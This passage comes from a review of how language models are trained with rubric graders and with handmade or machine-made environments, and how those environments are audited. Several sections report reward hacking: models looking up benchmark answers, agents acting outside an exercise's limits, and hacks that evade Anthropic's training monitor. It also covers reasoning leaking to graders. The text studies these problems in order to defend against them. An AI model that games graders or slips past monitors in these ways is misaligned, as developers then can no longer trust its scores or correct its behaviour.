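A single grader can also give the same answer different scores. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five scores for each answer. Guan and colleagues, when filtering training data, took the lowest of several scores because any one reading may miss a problem. Suppose a grader detects a real violation 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and that its readings are independent. With five readings, taking the lowest score catches 99% of violations but rejects 41% of good answers. Taking the median catches 68% of violations and rejects fewer than 1% of good answers. The lowest score therefore makes sense when good answers are plentiful and keeping a bad one would be harmful.

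Like LEARN-Opt's analysers, several graders may make the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they don't rule out that the judges share errors with the training graders. The doctor should therefore also read some answers that every grader scored highly.

### Rubrics by experts and by models

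Even a grader that makes no mistakes is limited by the rubric it applies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their best medical model with the version before training. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

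The rubrics in that experiment came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 of its criteria, covering 500 prompts, by what the grader had to check. They did the same for HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians.

| Share of rubric weight | RubricHub (model-written) | HealthBench (physician-written) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards something for being there | 90.2% | 76.1% |
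| Checks for errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 22.5% |

The physicians gave more than twice as much weight to what an answer should avoid. This may help explain the long answers, since adding material is the surest way to satisfy a rubric that mostly lists things to include. But the two collections cover different prompts, and nobody trained one model on each, so the comparison shows that the rubrics differ in content, but not that they produce different results. Having experts write the rubrics doesn't remove the problem either, since Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their comparison of judges on HealthBench.

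Others have tried to limit the damage from imperfect rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same subset for every attempt at a prompt so that the scores stay comparable. The model then can't rely on satisfying any one criterion. This probably suits long rubrics best. If the diagnosis rubric lost one of its three criteria at random, it would lose the criterion that checks the diagnosis a third of the time, and the cautious wrong answer would then get full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

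### What the author contributes

Bai and colleagues describe their preference model as a distillation of a language model's interpretations of 16 principles written by people. The language model applied those principles in 182,831 comparisons, and finding out what "harmful" meant in practice requires looking at its judgments.

Changing the grading model can change the reward even when the written rubric stays the same. In the Scale AI experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B applied identical rubrics, but the model being trained learned different things from their grades. Whoever chooses the grader, perhaps to save money, therefore helps design the reward rule.

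Rules can also change when people reword them for a model to apply. When Anthropic gathered principles from the public, people proposed rules such as "The AI should not do X". The training method needed instructions to choose the response that was "more X", so staff rewrote the proposals into the sentences the model used. They describe this step as subjective.

People who write a standard keep more control if they also decide hard cases. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and adds borderline examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. Guo and Wolfe found that a short rubric for each prompt made grading more accurate, even though the Spec should in theory have been enough. Authors have a fair claim to have set the standard if they read the disputed judgements and amend the text, but not if they write a principle and never read the judgements that result.

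### Letting models draft the criteria

The case for model-written criteria is mainly scale. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 32,325 prompts, and the 500 they examined had about 26 criteria each. If every prompt had that many, experts writing one criterion a minute would need about 14,000 hours. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models because expert rubrics in medicine and science were scarce. The models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They worked from reference answers, which gave the criteria some basis in existing knowledge. Having models draft criteria can also leave people with the easier job of reviewing them, as it did for Guo and Wolfe.

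The main objection is that criteria contain decisions about values. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make, and that people need written rules they can debate and revise. One such trade-off is whether to tell a frightened patient about a rare but fatal possibility. A model will assign some weight to this, possibly without anyone noticing that it has made a choice.

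A drafting model may also copy preferences that its developers don't want. Sodhi and colleagues extracted a second rubric from the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well. It penalised invented details and excessive validation, while the rubric from ordinary users favoured agreement and confidence. The criteria in both rubrics sound sensible, and someone who saw only the headings could easily approve either.

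Reviewers could spend their time on the parts that models seem to do badly. For a medical rubric, a model can list the facts a good answer should mention, and a doctor can set the weights and add criteria that penalise dangerous mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing different weights and extra negative criteria but haven't yet done so. Sodhi and colleagues are unsure how reliably people can remove an unwanted preference by editing a rubric, because the edited rubric might train a model that misbehaves in a new way.

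## Building training environments by hand and by machine

A language model needs an environment in which to attempt a task before a rubric or reward program can score the attempt. The environment may be a copy of a codebase, a spreadsheet program or an imitation holiday-rental site. People can build these environments by hand or have language models write them.

The handmade trade is largely private. The interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026 give some idea of how it works.

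### What developers buy

An environment often comes as a container, a package of files and software that a developer can copy many times. In an imitation of Airbnb, for example, the agent reads the page's structure, clicks and types. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a grader checks the answer. An imitation site can support hundreds of tasks, while a codebase often comes with only one because setting up another codebase takes fairly little work.

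Specialist start-ups build many of these environments. Data firms such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments too. According to one founder, their main advantage is that they already have the workers. AI developers also have their own teams build environments, which avoids a vendor's margin and keeps training plans confidential. Product firms such as Salesforce and Slack know the quirks of their own software best. Barber and Denain think some partnerships between product firms and AI developers probably include work on environments.

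Interviewees gave these prices, except the one for a simple website copy, which comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

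If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. But using a task may cost more than buying it. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training. If a cheap task teaches the model nothing, the developer can therefore lose more on computing than it saved on the purchase.

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is small compared with computing budgets, since OpenAI's research computing alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. The prices come from a few people and may have changed since January. In August, start-ups were still raising nine-figure sums to supply environments, according to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

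Interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Experts are not especially hard to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't pasting in a language model's output. One researcher complained that many website copies are buggy and useless because their builders had a language model write the code and barely looked at it. Graders also need many rounds of revision before they resist reward hacking. For people who write tasks, domain knowledge and prompting skill reportedly matter more than a machine learning background.

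### How hard a task should be

As with the delivery-charge task, a group of attempts gives the model something to learn from only if some pass and others fail. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, all n attempts in a group pass with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
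|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 92% |

Several interviewees put the minimum pass rate at about 2–3%, which fits their wish for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a developer who makes only eight attempts per task would see all eight fail about 85% of the time.

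Very hard tasks also need the most robust graders. If one attempt in 64 passes, the average score is about 0.016, so relative to the average that attempt gets +0.984 and each failure −0.016. Nearly all the learning then depends on whether the one success was real. If a model solves a task honestly 2% of the time and cheats its way past the grader 1% of the time, a third of its successes are cheats. On a task it solves honestly half the time, the same rate of cheating accounts for only 2% of successes.

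A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, but a model with a true pass rate of 2% would also fail 64 times in a row about 27% of the time. One founder therefore wanted a second annotator to solve any task with a zero pass rate without seeing the answer.

One interviewee suggested dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%. The model has less left to learn from a 70% task than from a 30% one, even though by the formula both produce the same number of mixed groups. The same person suggested starting with some tasks at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, so that the hardest become useful as the model improves. Tasks should also share skills, or progress on one won't help with the next.

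A fixed set of tasks eventually runs out, however well chosen. This gives developers a reason besides cost to automate the work, since a machine could keep making new environments at the right difficulty.

### POET, PAIRED and regret

Researchers tried automating environment design before language models could write useful programs. POET (2019) used evolutionary search to vary simulated terrain while agents learned to cross it. PAIRED (2020) trained an environment designer alongside two agents. The designer's reward was the second agent's score minus the first's. This difference estimates the first agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done.

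If the first agent solves a maze 20% of the time and the second solves it 80% of the time, the regret is 0.6. The designer gets no reward for a maze that is impossible or trivial, because both agents fail or both succeed. It gets the most reward from mazes that the second agent can solve but the first can't yet.

Liu and colleagues point out that these systems searched small design spaces people had defined in advance, such as the positions of walls in a grid. A language model can instead write the whole environment as a program.

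### AutoEnv

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOENV*, had language models turn short themes into small text games:

1. The language model Claude 4 Sonnet expands a theme into a description of the game's goals, rules and rewards, and then into a structured specification.
2. Coding agents write the game, a program that generates levels and a validator that checks the levels and estimates the highest possible reward.
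3. The agents run the code, read any error messages and edit it until it works or they reach a limit.

The researchers started with 100 themes. Ninety games ran without crashing or hanging, and 87 of those could reliably produce valid levels. The last automatic test compared an agent using a weaker language model with one using a stronger model. If the weaker agent consistently earned more reward, the researchers treated the reward as close to random and discarded the game. This left 65 games, of which they kept 36 that had varied rules and were neither trivial nor hopeless.

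The last test removed more games than the other two combined, but it can't detect every bad reward. A game with a loophole would pass if the stronger model exploited it more often.

Of the 25 themes that people had reviewed and revised, 80% led to games that passed every test, compared with 60% of the unreviewed themes. Review helped mainly by removing themes so abstract or repetitive that they led to inconsistent rules. With so few reviewed themes, part of the gap could be luck.

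Each theme cost $4.12 on average, or about $6.30 for each game that passed and $11.40 for each one kept, not counting the researchers' time.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the pipeline had probably built simpler games when the theme called for reversed meanings, though nobody had asked it to. In eight of the 36 games, words have reversed effects, so that poison restores health. Language models scored higher on these than on the ordinary games, yet performance fell by 68.8% when the researchers reversed the words in ordinary games and left the rules alone. Someone who had looked only at the scores might have decided that models cope well with misleading words.

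Zhang and colleagues built the games to compare ways of improving agents, most of which rewrite the agents' prompts and code. Their results therefore don't show how useful the games would be for reinforcement learning.

### Agent World Model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built something closer to the office software that developers buy. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, starts from 100 popular domain names, and GPT-5 then works in roughly the order a software team would:

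1. It invents applications such as shops, travel sites and finance tools. Filters keep those that store and change records, remove near-duplicates and limit the most common categories, which leaves 1,000.
2. It writes ten tasks for each application.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with records, so that every task is possible from the start.
4. It lists the operations an agent will need and writes the code for them. The average application has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.
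5. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after an attempt.

For example, if the task is to refund a customer's last order, the database needs customers, orders and payments, the agent needs a refund tool, and the check tests whether the agent refunded that order.

The pipeline runs each piece of code and returns any error to GPT-5, up to five times. The database, sample-data and application-code stages each succeeded about 87–88% of the time. These tests mostly catch crashes, and a refund tool that paid back twice the right amount would run without crashing.

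The reward combines the database check with a language model's judgement. GPT-5 reads the result of the check and the record of the attempt, then gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8 before training and 65.9 after training with the combined reward. It scored 60.0 after training with the check alone and 55.5 with the judgement alone. Because GPT-5 also wrote the check, the check and the judgement can share mistakes, as in the Reward Design Agent.

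For cost reasons, Wang and colleagues trained on 526 of the applications. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different numbers of applications. Training on only ten made the model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on a hundred improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

Depending on the model, 24% to 28% of the training tasks were never solved, so they could never provide a complete success to compare with a failure. Some were presumably too hard for small models, and others may have been impossible because of faults in the application.

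### Training on missing skills

Agent World Model produces the same environments whichever model will train in them. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from one agent's failures. The agent first attempts tasks in a target environment, such as a customer-service benchmark. A language model then compares the successes with the failures, lists skills that seem to matter and labels each skill in each attempt as present, missing or unnecessary.

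Suppose 50 failed attempts and 50 successful ones required finding the right customer record. If the skill was missing from 30 of the failures (60%) and 5 of the successes (10%), the gap is 50 percentage points. TRACE keeps a skill if this gap is at least 20 points and the skill is missing from at least 10% of all failed attempts. Comparing failures with successes filters out skills that the agent often lacks but can succeed without.

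For each skill, another language model writes an environment that rewards mainly that skill but keeps the target's tools and rules. Kang and colleagues train a small set of extra weights in each environment. For each new task, the original model picks the set that seems most relevant.

On τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, the pass rate rose from 32.9% to 47.0%. This was 9.2 points higher than the result of training directly on the benchmark's environment with the same number of attempts. A later version of *TRACE* reports that ten separate analyses found the same four main weaknesses, so the diagnosis seems fairly stable. But the failures came from the same benchmark environment used for the final score, so the result is good evidence that TRACE can prepare an agent for a known job, and weaker evidence that the agent would do better elsewhere.

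### Models that design their own training

In three projects from 2026, the model in training also designs the environments. They differ in how much of the design it controls.

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let the language model being trained change only the settings of a puzzle generator that people had written. In each puzzle, the model must guide several characters across a grid without letting them collide or fall into holes. After each round of training, the model reads a breakdown of its mistakes and decides how many puzzles of each size to include in the next 4,000, how many holes they should have and how often a character must wait for another.

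On puzzles with three characters, the final model found valid routes 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on one random choice of settings and 45.2% when the untrained version of the model chose the settings. The untrained version used only the four smallest grid sizes in the first redesigned round. The version in training spread its puzzles across all eight sizes, but made few with the largest grids, which were still too hard for it to learn much from.

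Telling the model which round it was in also helped, but adding details of the learning algorithm reduced the result to 38.8%, below the result with random settings. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of information and adopted the one that did best on their evaluation puzzles, so the 51.7% is probably somewhat inflated. Their paper also presents the model as a better environment designer than GPT and Gemini, but in its main results those systems only solve puzzles. The comparison doesn't include settings chosen by an expert.

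In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the model write whole puzzle environments, using ten human-supplied ones as examples. Their system, EvoEnv, relies on the fact that writing a procedure can be easier than carrying it out. A language model may write a correct sorting program in a few lines but make mistakes when it sorts a long list by reasoning in words. The program can then supply any number of new lists with their correct answers.

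Each new environment must pass five mechanical tests. For example, it must produce the same puzzle for the same random seed, and its scorer must accept the stored answer and reject altered ones. The model then reviews the code three times, and a single rejection excludes the environment. This review doesn't affect the model's reward as a designer, so training doesn't directly reward it for writing code just to pass the review.

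The model also attempts eight sample puzzles from the environment and must solve some but not all of them. By the formula for mixed groups, an environment with a true pass rate of 30% meets this condition 94% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 2% does so 15% of the time. The designer's reward is highest at a pass rate of 30%, because the model would soon master puzzles that it already solves half the time. A further bonus favours environments unlike earlier ones.

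In 100 training steps, one model added 840 environments to the original ten. Its average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 because the puzzles got harder, but the model still improved. Its accuracy on 50 unfamiliar handmade environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%.

Liu and colleagues automated the most with SPADE, in which the model writes puzzles, simulated experiments and tool-use tasks along with their rewards. They adapted PAIRED's idea of regret to need only one agent. The designer writes a hint for each environment, the same model plays with and without it, and the regret is the difference in average score. In one audio-tuning game, the model averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, a regret of 0.35.

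A designer could exploit this measure by hiding an arbitrary password in a game and nearly revealing it in the hint. The regret would be high, but the model would learn nothing general. SPADE forbids hints that give the exact answer. It also bases 60% of the designer's reward on how close the model's success rate without the hint is to the 40–60% range, which reduces the reward for unguessable passwords. Even so, only about a third of the games had success rates between 20% and 80% late in the main run.

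The model also needed outside material to keep its games varied. Liu and colleagues gave it passages from 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without these passages, the measured share of effectively distinct games fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

### What people still supplied

None of these systems started from nothing or chose its own final test.

| System | Starting material | Test for a new environment | Final measure |
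|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEnv | 100 themes, including 25 that people reviewed | It runs, makes valid levels and doesn't favour the weaker model; people then pick | None, because the games are themselves a benchmark |
| Agent World Model | 100 domain names | Each part runs, with some failures allowed | Three public benchmarks of tool use |
| TRACE | A target environment that marks success and failure | It isolates the missing skill and can score it automatically | Benchmarks from the target environments |
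| Chen and colleagues | A complete puzzle generator and reward rule | Settings stay within fixed limits | Puzzles with more characters than in training |
| EvoEnv | Ten puzzle environments | Five mechanical tests, self-review, mixed results and novelty | Eight public benchmarks |
| SPADE | 15,000 documents for each kind of environment | It runs, with an extra review for tool-use tasks | Eight benchmarks for games and three for tool use |

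A model wrote the reward rules as well as the environments in every project except the one by Chen and colleagues. People kept control mainly through the validity tests and the benchmarks used to evaluate the finished policy.

### Comparing handmade and machine-made environments

Machine-made environments are far cheaper. Wang and colleagues report a cost of $57 per 100 samples. If a sample is an application with its ten tasks, each task costs about six cents, compared with $200–2,000 for a handmade one. These figures leave out the work of building the pipeline. The products also differ, because the shop GPT-5 invented doesn't have to reproduce the quirks of a real company's software.

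Computing costs also reduce the saving. If a handmade task costs $1,000 to make and $2,400 in computing to use, the total is $3,400, and a free machine-made task would still cost $2,400. If all the handmade tasks worked, the free ones would cost more per usable task once more than 29% of them were useless. According to estimates from language-model reviews, faults blocked 12–14% of the tasks in Agent World Model and about half of the tasks in EnvScaler, another machine-made set. A developer could reduce the waste by dropping tasks that the model never solves early in training.

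Handmade environments have faults too, as the complaints about buggy website copies suggest. But none of these studies used the same checks on both handmade and machine-made environments, so they can't show which kind has more faults.

Machine-made sets offer far more settings than hand-built ones. Agent World Model has 1,000 applications, while τ²-Bench, which people built, has three. Machine-made sets can still be narrow in other ways. Number theory appeared in 68% of EvoEnv's generated environments. Agent World Model has no tasks in which the right response is to refuse, and its format rule penalises refusals. After training in its environments, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8.

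Liu and colleagues made the closest thing to a fair comparison of training results. They trained three sizes of model for 400 iterations on each of three kinds of environment: a fixed machine-made set, SPADE's changing set, and RLVE, which consists of 400 puzzle environments that people programmed by hand. RLVE adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles but keeps the same list of them. The table averages the results separately for four tests of mathematics, science and coding ("exams") and four sets of reasoning puzzles.

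| Training environments | 4B exams | 4B puzzles | 8B exams | 8B puzzles | 30B exams | 30B puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 28.6 | 61.0 | 38.7 | 62.2 | 38.3 |
| Fixed, machine-made | 49.3 | 30.5 | 61.3 | 40.7 | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| Handmade (RLVE) | 51.2 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 44.2 | 59.8 | 46.3 |
| Changing, machine-made (SPADE) | 51.1 | 37.1 | 63.6 | 47.5 | 65.1 | 51.5 |

The fixed machine-made set barely improved exam scores, so having a machine write the environments was not enough. SPADE did best on puzzles at every model size, but on exams it only matched the handmade set for the two smaller models. It clearly led on exams only with the largest model, which the handmade puzzles had made worse. SPADE also used more computing for the same number of iterations, because its model had to write the games and play extra rounds with hints.

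EvoEnv also led to higher average scores than RLVE for all three models that Shi and colleagues tested. One model was already strong at reasoning, and its average score rose from 72.4 to 74.8 with EvoEnv but fell to 69.2 with RLVE. This supports the idea that a capable model gains little from puzzles it has mostly mastered.

Both comparisons used small models and puzzles with checkable answers. None of these studies tested the choice a large developer faces between buying office tasks from a vendor at $1,000 each and generating thousands by machine. Testing this would require training one copy of the same model on each set of tasks with the same total budget, including computing and human review, then testing both copies on real office work that neither set of designers had seen.

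## Checking environments and reward rules before training

The pipelines that generate environments mostly test whether the code runs. Such tests can miss a task that nobody can do or a grader that rewards the wrong thing, and training will then favour whatever the grader accepts. Repairing an environment takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, so developers try to find these faults before training.

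Someone has to check that the task is possible, that the grader accepts correct work and rejects wrong work, that a model can't score without doing the task, and that the grader has access only to the information it should. Programs, models and people are good at different parts of this checking.

### Is the task solvable?

In the first test, a program applies the builder's own solution to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the grader, which takes very few resources. If the score is 0, something is broken. A pass doesn't prove that the agent can solve the task, because the builder may have used information that the agent won't have. In the online shop, for example, the builder may have worked from a price list that isn't on the agent's machine.

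A model can then attempt the task many times, and a single success without cheating shows that the task can be solved. If every attempt fails, a person should try the task with only the agent's instruction and tools, as one founder recommended to Barber and Denain. Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to let the model try first.

Impossible tasks waste computing and can also train a model to cheat, because if honest work can't pass, the algorithm can reinforce only attempts that cheat. Anthropic warns the outside organisations that test its models about a related problem. When an agent can't complete a task, perhaps because the target is offline, it often looks for another way through and may act outside the limits of the exercise. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. In September, Anthropic reported adding a misconfigured security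 exercise with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests.

### Does the grader accept correct work?

The best public evidence on this comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing finished models. Coding benchmarks have the same structure as many training tasks, with a codebase, an instruction and tests the agent can't see.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. To assemble it in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removed the unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which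 is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the instruction didn't give. One set of tests loaded a function by name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instruction didn't mention. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

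Suppose the shop's tests look for a function called `heavy_rate`, which the instruction doesn't mention. Four of eight attempts repair the delivery charge, but only one happens to use that name. That attempt gets +0.875, while the other three correct repairs get −0.125, the same as the failures. With enough tasks like this, the policy may learn to guess how test-writers name things.

A model is well suited to finding such faults because it can write a dozen different correct solutions, and a program can run the grader on all of them. When a solution fails, a person still has to decide whether it was really correct and whether a competent engineer would have worked out the missing requirement from the surrounding code. The three reviewers in 2024 let many of these problems through, and OpenAI learned where to look again only after a stronger model failed repeatedly. This is a reason to repeat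 the check as models improve.

### Does it reject wrong work?

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, and withdrew the recommendation. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 of them. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

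- AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, several times per task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks.
- Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249.

The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. To notice a missing test, a reviewer has to think of a requirement and then find that nothing checks it. Experienced engineers may be better at this because they know what usually goes wrong.

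Both audits may understate the problem. The first examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most of the tests that are too easy to pass. A lenient grader is arguably the worse fault in training, because the algorithm will reinforce the faulty work that the grader accepts. One person told Barber and Denain that soundness matters most, meaning that the model should get a high reward only if it actually solved the task.

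Programs can do the routine checks by running the grader on the untouched starting copy, an empty answer and a collection of deliberately wrong attempts, all of which should fail. For the shop, the collection might include a repair that corrects the charge for heavy parcels but breaks it for light ones. A model can write many plausible wrong attempts, and a person can add the mistakes that would matter most to customers.

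Each correction to a grader can create the opposite fault. A new test that catches a bad repair may also reject a good one, so the developer has to run the revised grader on all the correct solutions again. This is probably one reason graders need so many rounds of revision.

### Can an attempt score without doing the task?

A grader that judges every answer correctly can still reward an agent that looked the answer up. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

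The website Hyrax (2026) gives a second-hand account of a Cursor study that tried to measure this. Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of the benchmark tasks it solved. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with the records sealed and internet access restricted.

If those figures are right, the model had retrieved answers for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points when it couldn't. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself, but looked up the answers anyway. A developer who checks only whether a model can do a task would therefore miss how it does the task when an easier method is available.

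A program can search an environment for copies of the answer and block network access. It will catch only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, so a capable model should then explore a sealed copy of the environment and try to earn reward by any means. A person has to judge what the model finds, because the same action can be cheating in one task and good practice in another. For example, engineers routinely read a codebase's history, which is a problem only when the history contains the answer.

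Some answers are already in the model from its earlier training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each SWE-bench Verified problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included information about a later release of the software, which introduced a setting that the tests required but the instruction never mentioned. Sealing the environment doesn't remove what the model has already learned, so the developer has to write new tasks or keep the tasks out of earlier training data.

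A model can also read trial attempts and flag suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the monitoring that the company uses during training. For about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitoring caught the hack often enough to rate it as severe. The first version implies that the test covered the whole system, but Anthropic says in a revised version that it tested a key component.

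Several of the attempts that the monitor missed looked like ordinary work. It did not reliably detect attempts that completed only the part of a task the grader would check, or that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A reviewer needs to know what the task was for to catch these, so the person who wrote the task or an expert in the subject is better suited to review them.

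### Does the grader see only what it should?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. The reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence if the grader also sees it, so OpenAI hid it from its judge model.

Anthropic also tries to keep a model's reasoning hidden from its graders, but an error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of the attempts used to train Mythos Preview. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the final model's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible.

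Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the error was easy to find. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for this reasoning.) Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, suggests reading 100 randomly chosen examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of them contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is

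1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

Reading a sample of attempts works poorly for finding rare leaks. A separate error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the attempts used to train Opus 4.6. At a rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who read 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding the leak, and would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

A program could carry out Redwood's other suggestion, which is to take a finished attempt, change only the reasoning and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader can probably see the reasoning. A program could also put a nonsense word in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input, which would detect a leak even when it doesn't affect the score. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, although it admits it is speculating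 about how Anthropic works.

People are most useful here for deciding what information the grader may receive. An earlier exposure, in Claude Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding it was a priority. No program would have flagged the exposure until someone had written a rule against it.

Redwood doesn't think these accidents are the main reason Claude's written reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, and it notes that Anthropic's safety case at the time did not rely much on the reasoning. It is more concerned that a company that repeatedly fails to follow its own training plan can't fully trust its own safety tests. The leak may have continued after Mythos Preview. Webull, a trading platform, reports that a later Anthropic document estimated that leakage affected at least 2.7% of attempts for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new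 controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%.

### Anthropic's April freeze

Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 is the most detailed public account of what happens when a developer can't keep up with these checks. Anthropic had noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and had been building tools to monitor what its models learn since that model. The tools grew from a few automated classifiers into a review of every environment before and during training.

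By spring 2026, a person had to rule on every environment that this system flagged, and faults were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In February, Anthropic had rolled back three days of a training run because of reward hacking. It then found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. Several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments had caused this, and tracing them revealed other problems in code that had become messy over time.

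During the month-long freeze on environment changes that began in April, Anthropic's staff rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now meet, and added technical measures against training on reasoning. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired their own work. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before re-entering training.

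Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments during the freeze, but the detection system still missed some flawed ones. In other cases the system correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. It checked whether each environment rewarded goals that reached far beyond the immediate task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model score. No environment rated highly on either count, and staff who read the highest-rated ones found nothing concerning. By contrast, Anthropic had not measured how well its main check for reward hacks worked.

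This account comes entirely from Anthropic. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but it omits the figures an outsider would need to judge the new process: the number of environments, the share of correct flags that reviewers dismissed, and the number of faults that remained after re-certification. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. The results support the idea that such faults matter, but can't show how many the April overhaul removed.

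### Where the remaining faults come from

An invented example shows how flawed environments can get past both a monitor and human reviewers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, 100 of them flawed. The monitor flags 80 of the flawed ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers correctly dismiss the 90 false alarms but also dismiss a quarter of the true flags, so 20 flawed environments go back into training. The developer repairs the other 60. That leaves 40 flawed environments, including the 20 that the monitor missed.

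In general, the number that remains is

F × [1 − c × (1 − d)],

where F is the number of flawed environments, c is the share that the monitor catches and d is the share of true flags that reviewers dismiss. Here that is 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 40. The table changes one thing at a time and assumes that every repair works.

| Change | Flawed environments left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Monitor raises half as many false alarms | 40 |
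| Monitor misses half as many, so it catches 90 | 32.5 |
| Reviewers dismiss half as many true flags | 30 |
| Monitor catches all 100 | 25 |
| A second person rereads every dismissed flag | 25 |
| Developer reworks everything the monitor flags | 20 |
| Builders make half as many flawed environments | 20 |

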